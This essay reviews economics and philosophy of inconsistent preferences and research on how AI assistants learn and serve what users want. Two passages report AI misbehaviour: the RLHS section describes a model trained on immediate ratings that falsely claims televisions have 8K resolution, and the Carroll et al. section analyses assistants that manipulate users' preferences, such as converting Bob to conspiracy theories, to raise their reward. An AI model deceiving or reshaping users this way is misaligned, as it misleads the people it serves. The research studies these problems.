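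Psychological research on two systems of thinking doesn't explain where a consistent underlying preference would come from. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling, the reflective system has a clear goal that impulse obstructs. But as Infante and colleagues point out, reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mostly support it. There is no obvious reason to expect the reflective system to produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

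Infante and colleagues test whether errors cause Joe's inconsistency by imagining a version of him who makes none. This SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact, but he has the same feelings as Joe. They ask whether he would still take the cake when it is at the front.

He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still needs a way to weigh health against enjoyment, and more facts or quicker calculation may not give him one. If his reasoning favoured fruit, he would have the self-control to take it. But if his reasoning leaves the matter open, he still feels drawn to whatever is in front of him, and he can follow that feeling without breaking any rule of reasoning. So he may choose exactly as Joe does.

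If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking for fruit and cake, perhaps arbitrarily. But a ranking that an imaginary person invents to satisfy a rule is hardly a preference that Joe had all along.

This argument applies when a person understands the options and cares about several things but hasn't settled how much each one matters. It doesn't apply to choices based on a factual mistake. If Joe picks the cake because he thinks it contains no sugar, SuperReasoner will know that it does.

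Hausman agrees that there is no inner agent, but replies that purification doesn't need one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Knowing what matters to him and what mistakes he tends to make is enough for us to conclude that he would be better off with fruit. Hausman also thinks that a person's preferences are evidence of what is good for them, and that satisfying those preferences is not itself what makes their life go well. This evidence can be useful even if it is incomplete.

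In response, *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds detail to Joe's story. He values his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he would have regretted it if he had left his money at home and had to settle for the cheaper fruit. Which choice Joe regrets therefore depends on where he is. Asking him which setting best represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on that too.

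Hausman also suggests measuring preferences in settings free of bias. Infante and colleagues respond with the example of preference reversals, in which people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Choosing and pricing are both reasonable ways to elicit a preference, and neither is obviously the unbiased one.

Hausman's version of Joe is still believable. If someone regrets nearly every binge, in nearly every mood, and has told friends so for years, that is good evidence of what he wants. The added detail shows only that regret isn't always decisive.

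### Doing without the inner agent

Thoma sees a dilemma in the idea of a purified preference. If people already have such preferences, they act against their own judgment whenever they choose inconsistently, which is hard to believe of everyone who picks Gambles 1 and 4. If these are only the preferences people would have in better conditions, someone has to explain why they should count as the person's own.

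Philosophers have since defended purification by defining rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, whatever process produced them. On this account, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were made coherent with as little change as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires taking fruit today, but intends to take the cake. Changing only his intention to take the cake would make his attitudes coherent, so his purified preference is for fruit. This conclusion doesn't require assuming that a hidden part of Joe wanted fruit all along.

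But Joe would also become coherent if he dropped his intention to stay healthy, and that too is a single change. A defender can break the tie by appealing to the common view that health is usually good for people. This works if preferences are only evidence of welfare, as Hausman holds, because other evidence can then decide between two equally close versions. The drawback is that this relies again on an outsider's view of a good life, because Joe's own attitudes don't favor either version.

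Another way to defend the idea of true preferences is to accept that they may depend on context and look at why a particular choice changed. If Joe switched to cake because the fruit was hidden behind a pillar, the change came from missing information, and a friend can reasonably correct it. If he switched because seeing the cake reminded him how much he enjoys it, the change may reflect something he values. An observer can then correct the mistake about the fruit without deciding what Joe wants in every setting. However, the same display can both inform Joe about the cake and distract him from his other concerns.

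Thoma's own solution starts from what people want in the options, such as taste, health or a low price, rather than from a ready-made ranking of the options. Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, but Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, argues that the attitudes that best explain a choice often concern only some aspects of the options. On this view, a person can make a mistake by their own standards. For example, Joe wants to avoid sugar but misreads a label and picks the sweeter yoghurt.

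This also gives a reason for leaving pairs unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do. Infante and colleagues are suspicious of any method that relies only on choices that don't vary with context. Thoma replies that both of Joe's choices can be reasonable ways of balancing what he wants, and that his switching shows his wants aren't precise enough to decide between the options. When he never reverses a choice, his wants probably do decide it.

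In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) extends the argument with the example of a person choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute. The other is large and tacky, with a long commute but nature nearby. The person picks the small flat after a bad journey and the large one after seeing landscape photographs in the estate agent's office. Even if a rational person should settle on one ranking and keep to it, it doesn't follow that there is a particular ranking this person should settle on. Until they settle on one, there is no fact about which flat is better for them, so more data can't reveal it.

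It is hard to know how often people lack a definite ranking of their options, because someone who had one but often misjudged the options would make much the same inconsistent choices. Thoma shows that an observer can't assume a hidden ranking exists, but the argument doesn't establish that one is missing in any given case.

### More options instead of better ones

Sugden goes further and stops trying to say which option is better for a person. As Thoma describes his standard, a person is better off whenever they gain an option without losing any. If a cafeteria that sold only fruit starts selling cake too, Joe is better off, whichever he takes and however often he changes his mind. Sugden addresses his advice to the people affected, not to a planner who decides for them. Each of those people has an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want.

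This standard does not require a theory of mistakes, but it can rank very few pairs of menus. It cannot rank a menu with only fruit against a menu with only cake, because neither contains the other. The director also cannot use it to decide how to arrange the counter, since both arrangements offer the same desserts.

People may also want fewer options. Schubert, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), objects that Sugden assumes people unsure of their future preferences will reject every kind of self-constraint. Someone who wants to develop a skill or drop a habit may want to remove options that would get in the way. Sugden replies, in a paper with the same main title, that his account leaves room for self-development and that people want to constrain themselves less often than Schubert thinks.

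Allcott and colleagues let people limit their own time on social media on their phones, and most did, which gives Schubert some support. Sugden could reply that the limits were an extra option, which people were free to ignore. That is true on the day people set the limits, but a day later they have fewer options than they would otherwise have had, and some of them want this. Bernheim's guilty sharer raises a different problem, because he would be happier if nobody had offered him the equal split.

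### Choosing for someone else

These positions give different advice to anyone who has to choose for another person. Suppose Joe is stuck in a meeting and asks a colleague to bring him a dessert. Someone who relies on revealed preference would look at what Joe usually takes, but that differs between the two displays. A purifier would bring whatever Joe would choose if he made no errors, provided they could work that out. Hausman would use Joe's regrets and long-standing aims as evidence, which probably favours fruit if Joe regrets cake wherever he is. Bernheim and Rangel would rule out yesterday's cake and accept any of the other three desserts, so the colleague would have to decide on some other basis, such as which queue is shorter. By Sugden's standard, the colleague would do better to bring several desserts and let Joe pick.

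An unconscious patient can't choose, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that all or most choices made by someone with severe dementia may be suspect. They suggest looking at what similar people with sound judgment choose, while allowing for differences in what the patient finds pleasant or distressing. In these cases someone else has to decide for the patient, and the disagreement is about how closely that decision should follow the choices and aims the patient did express.

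The disagreement largely disappears when one option is worse in a way the person cares about and no better in any other. Infante and colleagues give the example of household energy markets where competing suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. Even these critics of purification consider it reasonable to call that a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel could exclude the choice because the customer misunderstood the prices, and on Thoma's account the customer wanted to save money and chose the wrong means. Someone acting for the customer can pick the cheaper tariff without a theory of the true self, because the options differ only in price. They can't do so as easily if the more expensive supplier also answers the phone faster, since the customer may care about that too and may never have decided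 how much it is worth.

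## How well can an assistant estimate what a person wants?

Joe's colleague can at least draw on years of lunches with him, but an assistant has only the evidence a person leaves or provides. Some kinds of evidence take more effort to provide than others.

| Evidence | Example from the homework student | What the student has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Sixteen requests for hints, four for solutions | Nothing extra |
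| Written instructions | "Start with a hint" | Think ahead for a few minutes |
| Answers to questions | "Yes, I have an exam in three weeks" | Put up with an interruption |
| Judgments after the outcome | A rating once the exam results are out | Remember which help was useful |
| Reactions to a record of use | A response to a chart of the term's requests | Let someone analyse the chat history |

### Choices against instructions

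Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared past choices with written instructions. Adults in the United States chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without being told that these choices would be used to score the AI.

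One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices and another received the person's instructions. Each then predicted the 13 new choices. People had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonuses could depend on what the agents chose. Ellis and Huang dropped six people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267 people.

| What Claude knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
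|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from hard pairs or from pairs that test for the kind of inconsistency Allais described. Claude learned less from easy pairs, since nearly everyone answers them the same way.

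The instructions people wrote seem to have fallen short because people found them hard to write. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's versions. Claude's versions predicted almost as well as the choices themselves, so written instructions can carry the information. But Claude wrote them by studying the choices, and when GPT-5.4 did the same, its versions predicted no better than people's own.

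Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. They were about equally accurate for people who showed none of the Allais-type inconsistencies. Each additional inconsistency, up to four, lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies care about more aspects of a lottery and have trouble putting them all into words.

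People also couldn't tell which method suited them. Among those for whom one of the two agents was better, 56% picked that agent when they had to choose one to act for them, which isn't significantly more than chance. So letting users decide how an assistant learns about them may not get them the more accurate method.

All these percentages measure how well an agent predicts later choices, so they can't show that an assistant should serve those choices. Suppose Savage, who changed his mind after writing out Allais's tickets, had instructed an agent to choose consistently across the two pairs. Whenever he slipped back into his old pattern, an agent that copied his habit would have scored higher than one that followed his instructions. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preference may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences differ.

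An assistant often has both a person's choices and their written instructions, and the two can conflict. The two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of questions. When Claude had both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicts. How much a person's written instructions count may therefore depend on which company's model they use.

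### Do people know what drives their choices?

An assistant could ask which considerations matter most to a person instead of asking for a full set of instructions. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. Each saw 15 pairs of imaginary emails and picked the one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

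People's choices depended mainly on effort. How strongly they wanted help had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. Yet when they ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first on average. Weighting the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, while weighting them equally predicted 58.9%. Lai and colleagues also derived weights from the choices themselves. These predicted 61.3%, but they had an advantage because they were tested on the same 750 comparisons used to derive them.

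People were less mistaken than the headline result suggests. On average they ranked urgency 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they had hardly overlooked effort. Urgency may also matter differently for routine and new requests, which a single average would not show. People wanted help with urgent emails more when the request was routine, though the study was too small to establish this. Someone who welcomes an AI draft for an urgent routine email but not for an urgent unfamiliar one is right to say that urgency matters to them.

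Lai and colleagues also found that people mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave on the spot and in 66% of their reflections at the end. They think this suggests that people reconstruct their reasons afterwards. However, the reflections covered 2.8 themes on average and the on-the-spot reasons only about one, so most themes would have come up more often in the reflections anyway. Mentions of effort or complexity also roughly doubled.

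*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a larger study of real chatbot replies, found that it matters how people express a preference. It used PRISM data from 1,396 people, who said how important various qualities were to them before rating a total of 29,347 replies. Longer replies scored higher, though the survey hadn't asked about length.

People's stated priorities were somewhat informative. Those who cared more than others about a quality, such as creativity, gave relatively high ratings to models that other participants found strong on it. But the priorities hardly predicted which measurable features of a text people would reward. Concrete requests are more useful to an assistant than a general priority, such as a score of 90 out of 100 for helpfulness. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they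 rated later ones.

Even so, information about the individual barely improved predictions. The best use of it raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11. *PRISM-X* (Chen et al., 2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and also found only marginal gains from training on one person's data.

This seems to conflict with Ellis and Huang's finding that two choices can reveal a lot. The likely explanation is that lotteries differ mainly in risk and payout, so a couple of choices show how cautious someone is, while chatbot replies differ in dozens of ways. The typical PRISM participant also had only six conversations.

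### Instructions with conditions

Written instructions have one clear advantage over choices because they can include conditions. The student can write "hints by default, but give me the solution if I ask twice." To learn this rule from behaviour, an assistant would need to try both responses many times, and it might still mistake the rule for a change of mind. Under the written rule, a second request for the solution doesn't contradict the student's stable preference.

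*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) analyzes 1,500 short answers from the PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, in which participants described how an AI should always behave. Some distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request, saying, for instance, that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others set limits that no request should override, such as never recommending anything illegal.

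Many answers distinguished professional settings from storytelling, though the paper doesn't count how many. The question encouraged this distinction by giving professional help and storytelling as examples of contexts in which people might want changes. Those people may well have meant what they wrote, but without the examples they might have written about something else.

An instruction can also be too vague to follow. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant that the AI should cite reliable sources, some that it should present every side, and some that it should share unpopular views. An assistant told only to be truthful would have to ask what the person meant.

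### Asking people who don't know yet

Asking people what they want works only if they have an answer. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, which affects what ground the boots can handle. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that an assistant should help such a person form a preference. A question is enough for features like price, but for others, people need to see examples or hear an explanation before they can say what they want. Which of these a person needs depends on what they already know.

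Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% after asking for an explanation. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference and didn't ask again later, so some of these answers may not reflect real preferences.

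They then built CoShop, a test in which AI models help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books. Each simulated shopper has a hidden target, which is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The shopper starts out aware of only a few of their own preferences. They discover more when the model asks about a feature, shows it in an example or explains it, depending on the feature. After up to five turns, the model recommends five items and the shopper picks one.

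Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target product 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full list of preferences from the start. When it had to learn those preferences through conversation, the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% of the time when some preferences required examples or explanations to bring out. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly.

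Newer models may score higher. Part of the problem is also easy to fix. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers gave it complete item descriptions instead of brief ones.

CoShop assumes that every shopper has a hidden target product and never changes their mind about a feature. A real first-time boot buyer may have no such target. If the assistant explains lug depth, the buyer will probably compare boots by lug depth. If it explains width instead, they may buy a different pair and be just as pleased. In that case the assistant has helped create the preference it satisfies, so the buyer's satisfaction isn't evidence that it found an existing preference.

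The same thing can happen with the student. At eleven at night, an assistant could reasonably ask "Do you want to be ready for the exam?" or "Do you want to get some sleep?" The student could answer yes to each, and the two answers call for different kinds of help. The assistant could mention both considerations in one question, or ask one way tonight and another way next week to see whether the answer changes.

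### Judging with hindsight

Someone who buys a television on an assistant's advice learns how good the advice was when they switch it on. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this makes ratings given straight after a chat dangerous to train on. Such a rating depends on how the person expects things to turn out, so an assistant can earn a better one by raising false hopes. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

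1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. The user or another evaluator sees the outcome and then rates the assistant.
4. Training steers the assistant towards responses that earn good ratings at this later point.

The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by making a false promise. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the assistant has no reason to lie, as long as the errors don't depend on what it told the user.

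Liang and colleagues trained small models this way, using a larger model to play the shoppers and rate the assistant. They scored each outcome by its real benefit to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have done scored 0.8. Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of rating, but the average benefit rose only with hindsight ratings and fell below zero with immediate ones. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings wrongly described two televisions as having 8K resolution when none on offer did.

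In a further experiment, 200 people shopped with the help of one of two trained models.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models almost the same before they knew the outcome, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. But the researchers had told people what they needed, such as 8K resolution, and whether they got it was a matter of fact. The experiment shows that hindsight exposes false claims, but it doesn't test whether hindsight helps when people are unsure what they want.

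Outside a simulation, the outcome of an assistant's advice may be hard to judge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that the results of financial or career advice can take a long time to appear and can depend on many other things, and that some personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried collecting delayed ratings in everyday life. Their browser extension prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ended, and again when something related happened, such as a booking confirmation arriving after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, eight people gave follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When they changed their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, often because they had checked other sources. The study shows that the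 method can work, but eight people are too few to estimate how often people change their minds.

When people judge a decision in hindsight, luck also affects their judgment. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition to 692 people. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Everyone read that he had the operation, but some read that it succeeded and others that it failed. They then rated the decision from −3 to 3. When his doctor had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. The bias appeared even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

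Luck matters less when a developer pools many ratings. If 92% of operations succeed and 8% fail, the decision's average rating is about 1.70, close to the rating after a success. An assistant learning from a single user can't average out luck this way, so after one bad result it may conclude that the user dislikes taking risks, when the user only dislikes having lost. Pooling also works poorly for rare disasters, because advice with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin will look excellent in most samples. A simulation could help by showing evaluators a range of possible outcomes instead of one.

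### Seeing a record of one's own use

A person can also judge their use of an assistant as a whole. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, September 2026) reports a study in which 52 people in the United States saw an analysis of their own chats. All regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Together they uploaded 140,834 messages, some from as early as December 2022.

A language model identified the personal questions and sorted them by whether the user wanted the AI to give a judgment or to help them reach their own. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is asking for a judgment, while one who asks what might affect whether the criticism was fair is asking for help reaching their own. The share of questions asking for a judgment, decision or finished message grew over the period.

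Before seeing the analysis, people had a poor idea of their own habits. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common type of request. As a group, they guessed that having the AI make decisions was the fourth most common of eight types, but it was the most common. They guessed that asking it to lay out the considerations on a moral or social question was second, but it was second to last.

Many, though far from all, disliked what they saw. In written responses, 35 people expressed surprise, and one "felt a little gross". Asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for judgments and decisions. Twenty-five people said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they wanted to, and four said they used it less than they wanted to. Asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support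 for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards support and six towards direction.

One good reason to give these reactions more weight than the use itself is that people make requests one at a time, and each can seem sensible without the person ever deciding how much to rely on an assistant overall. The analysis gave them information they had lacked. Someone who believed they mostly used AI to think things through corrects a factual mistake when they learn that they mostly ask it for answers.

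But the charts showed only how often people had asked for judgments, not what happened as a result. If the AI was right about the manager and saved someone a week of worry, that appeared in the chart as one more request for a judgment. Asking the AI to write a text saying "I can't make it" fell into the same broad category, though few people would feel they had given up much.

The wording may have influenced people too. Cheng and colleagues took care not to suggest that relying on AI was harmful, and asked people only about its benefits. But they labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather see themselves in the second description. The participants were also unusually willing to upload their chats. Of the 139 who qualified, 52 finished the study.

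A reaction to a chart is also a momentary judgment, and the study didn't follow people to see whether they changed their habits. One participant said they tend to let AI decide when they are stressed, and want to work things out themselves when life returns to normal. If this person saw the charts on a calm day, their reaction may hold only for calm days, just as Joe regrets the cake only in front of the mirror. The evidence would be stronger if they still wanted fewer judgments from the AI after a stressful week, and after seeing how its earlier advice turned out.

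## When should an assistant depart from the present request?

An accurate estimate of what a person wants doesn't by itself entitle an assistant to act on it. In the student's case, it is past eleven and the student has asked for the full solution, with an exam in three weeks. Some people think the assistant should provide the solution, others think it should help the student prepare for the exam, and others think assistants shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all.

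### The case for doing what was asked

How to handle the homework is the student's decision. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. A student who wants to go to bed has at least as good a claim to have their request followed.

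The student also knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether they have a headache or whether the teacher has dropped this topic from the exam. The assistant can't learn those facts from an average over twenty evenings, but the student takes them into account when making tonight's request.

Another argument for following the present request is that it keeps the assistant accountable, because the student can see at once whether it has done what they asked. If the assistant serves a preference it has inferred, the student can't check the inference and may not be able to tell whether a refusal is meant to benefit them or the company. A company that wanted to save computing power could have its assistant give hints instead of long solutions and claim that this helps students learn. A company that charges by use has the opposite incentive, to conclude that its users really want longer conversations.

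OpenAI gives a related reason in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains its written policy for how its models should behave. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument also applies to what is good for one person, because one company's idea of a well-spent evening would then be applied to hundreds of millions of people.

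There is also a technical reason for distrust. A student's record of choices fits even the absurd theory that they always pick what they want least. Armstrong and Mindermann, cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), showed that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule such theories out. Any company that claims to have found the preference behind people's choices has therefore made an assumption about which choices are mistakes.

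The weakness of this position is that circumstances influence what people request. A company can design a product that encourages requests people will regret, then defend itself by saying that it only did what they asked.

### The case for a longer view

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They have in mind conversations about relationships, habits, hard decisions and personal goals. For coding or summarising a document, they accept immediate preference as a reasonable target.

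Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, but a developer who collects ratings one answer at a time won't see the problem. They contrast this reassurance with the behavior of trusted mentors and therapists, who are willing to say unwelcome things.

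Under one proposal, users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it briefly explains why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. The user can overrule it or switch roles at any time.

Training such a mode requires some measure of how things turned out. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

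- Developers can score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the question too early.
- They can train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out.
- They can compare whole conversations by their results, preferring those that lead to less regret.

The easily collected signal is useful only if researchers first show that it predicts results people care about. Follow-up surveys also raise privacy problems, which Anderson and colleagues would limit by making the surveys optional and collecting little data. They reply to critics that the current alternative is training on engagement and approval, and that this also affects people's lives but receives less scrutiny.

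Another objection is that companies could get the same benefits by adding instructions or buttons to an ordinary model. Anderson and colleagues think these additions would constantly conflict with the model's training to please, and that later training could weaken their effect. That is plausible, but their paper is a proposal and includes no experiment comparing the two approaches.

The user's right to overrule the assistant addresses much of the worry about paternalism, but it also limits what the coach can do. A student who chooses the coach on Sunday might switch to the concierge on Thursday, so the coach helps mainly when the student wants a challenge at that moment or doesn't bother to change the setting.

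Well-being and reflective preference can also conflict. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, including one on satisfaction with life. After careful thought, a student might accept a miserable term to get a university place. An assistant trying to raise the student's questionnaire score would discourage this, while one following the student's reflective preference would help.

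### Roles instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues reject the assumption that serving a person means satisfying their preferences. They argue that people construct many preferences on the spot and that these can conflict from one setting to another, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean.

Tan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to the standards of its social role. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria specific to that job. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate what that ideal requires. On this view, a homework tutor has a reason to start with a hint, regardless of the student's mood or any estimate of their hidden preference, because tutors are supposed to help people learn. A school could publish that standard and check whether the system complies.

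Using the assistant's role to decide when it should depart from a request works best where the role is clear. A student can use ChatGPT as a tutor at eight, a cookery book at nine and a friend at eleven, without stating which role applies. Anderson and colleagues' modes partly solve this by letting the user pick the role, but the role then depends on the user's momentary choice.

People may also have the same disagreement about what makes a good assistant. One person imagines a butler who brings what is asked for without comment, while another imagines a secretary who asks whether you really want to send that letter. People could negotiate a shared answer for schools or clinics, where they can build on existing professional standards. For a general chatbot, they would still have to decide when it should question a request.

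The same paper also suggests, more modestly, that an assistant can represent options on several dimensions instead of forcing them into one score. This suggestion is easier to use. The assistant can tell the student that the full solution is better for sleep and worse for practice, without deciding how much each matters.

### When the assistant changes what people want

An assistant that talks to someone every day may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

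Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's health worries raises their satisfaction more than encouraging them to eat well. So it reassures her, and she comes to eat badly without guilt and really is satisfied. When she made her first request, Alice would have been horrified by this outcome. But she got the fast food she wanted that night, and she later approves of everything that happened.

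Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with an extended Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. In the ordinary version, an agent sees the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their version adds the person's state of mind and has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
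- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, covering their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the assistant can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the chance that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how good that step is in the judgment of a person in state of mind θ.

The ordinary model scores each step with a single reward function, but here a step can have a different score for every θ. If one policy is best under every θ, the assistant should follow it. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if there is no such policy.

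In the simplest example, an assistant decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out disliking them and scores a day of them at −100. After one day of exposure, he believes them and scores each further day at +100. If the assistant stops showing them, he goes back to disliking them. Suppose Bob scores a day without conspiracy theories at 0 in either state, and the assistant shows them for four days.

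| Whose judgment counts | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob before the first day | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −400 |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Bob after the last day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

Leaving Bob alone scores 0 in every row. An assistant that maximises his judgment at each moment will therefore convert him if given at least three days, because the gains then exceed the first day's loss. An assistant that maximises his final judgment will convert him even with only one day.

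Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond these numbers, for cases with two states of mind and a permanent change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an assistant that maximises moment-by-moment judgments over a long enough horizon will bring the change about. For example, if a change lowers the score by 100 once and raises it by 1 on each later day, the gains exceed the loss after a little over a hundred days.

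They compare eight objectives that an assistant could pursue and find a serious fault in each.

| Objective | Judgments that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off within three days |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Converting Bob pays off at once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The assistant holds people to views they may outgrow |
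| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had over time without the assistant | The assistant can't help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the assistant must leave their development unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | The assistant can't plan, and clickbait still pays |
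| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the assistant may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

An assistant that uses Bob's initial judgment has no reason to give him new views, since those will never count. But if Bob is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and it will convert him again if he recovers by chance.

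Relying on a person's initial judgments can also lead an assistant to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant guided by that ambition should urge him to become a poet and remain one. He hates being a poet once he becomes one, but the initial objective gives his misery no weight.

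Shortening the assistant's horizon helps in some cases and hurts in others. An assistant that looks only one day ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but a video site that looks only one click ahead has an incentive to show clickbait, because the user's later disappointment doesn't count. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as having no assistant. It then rules out any of these policies if another is better for some version of the person and no worse for the rest. Suppose the student judges tonight's options as follows.

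| | No help | Hints | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student planning on Sunday | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| The student at eleven tonight | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Hints are the only help that both versions of the student prefer to no help, so the assistant gives hints. If the tired student would rather have no help than hints, no form of help passes this test and the assistant must stay silent. The comparison with having no assistant is also a weak safeguard, because the student at eleven has an assistant that could provide the solution and may be dissatisfied with hints even if they are better than nothing.

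These objectives only roughly resemble existing methods. Carroll and colleagues liken real-time reward to recommender systems that learn from clicks, and final reward to RLHF, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore score higher if it flatters them or hides information. Hindsight ratings can expose false promises about a television, but they wouldn't show that an assistant had changed what the shopper wanted in a television.

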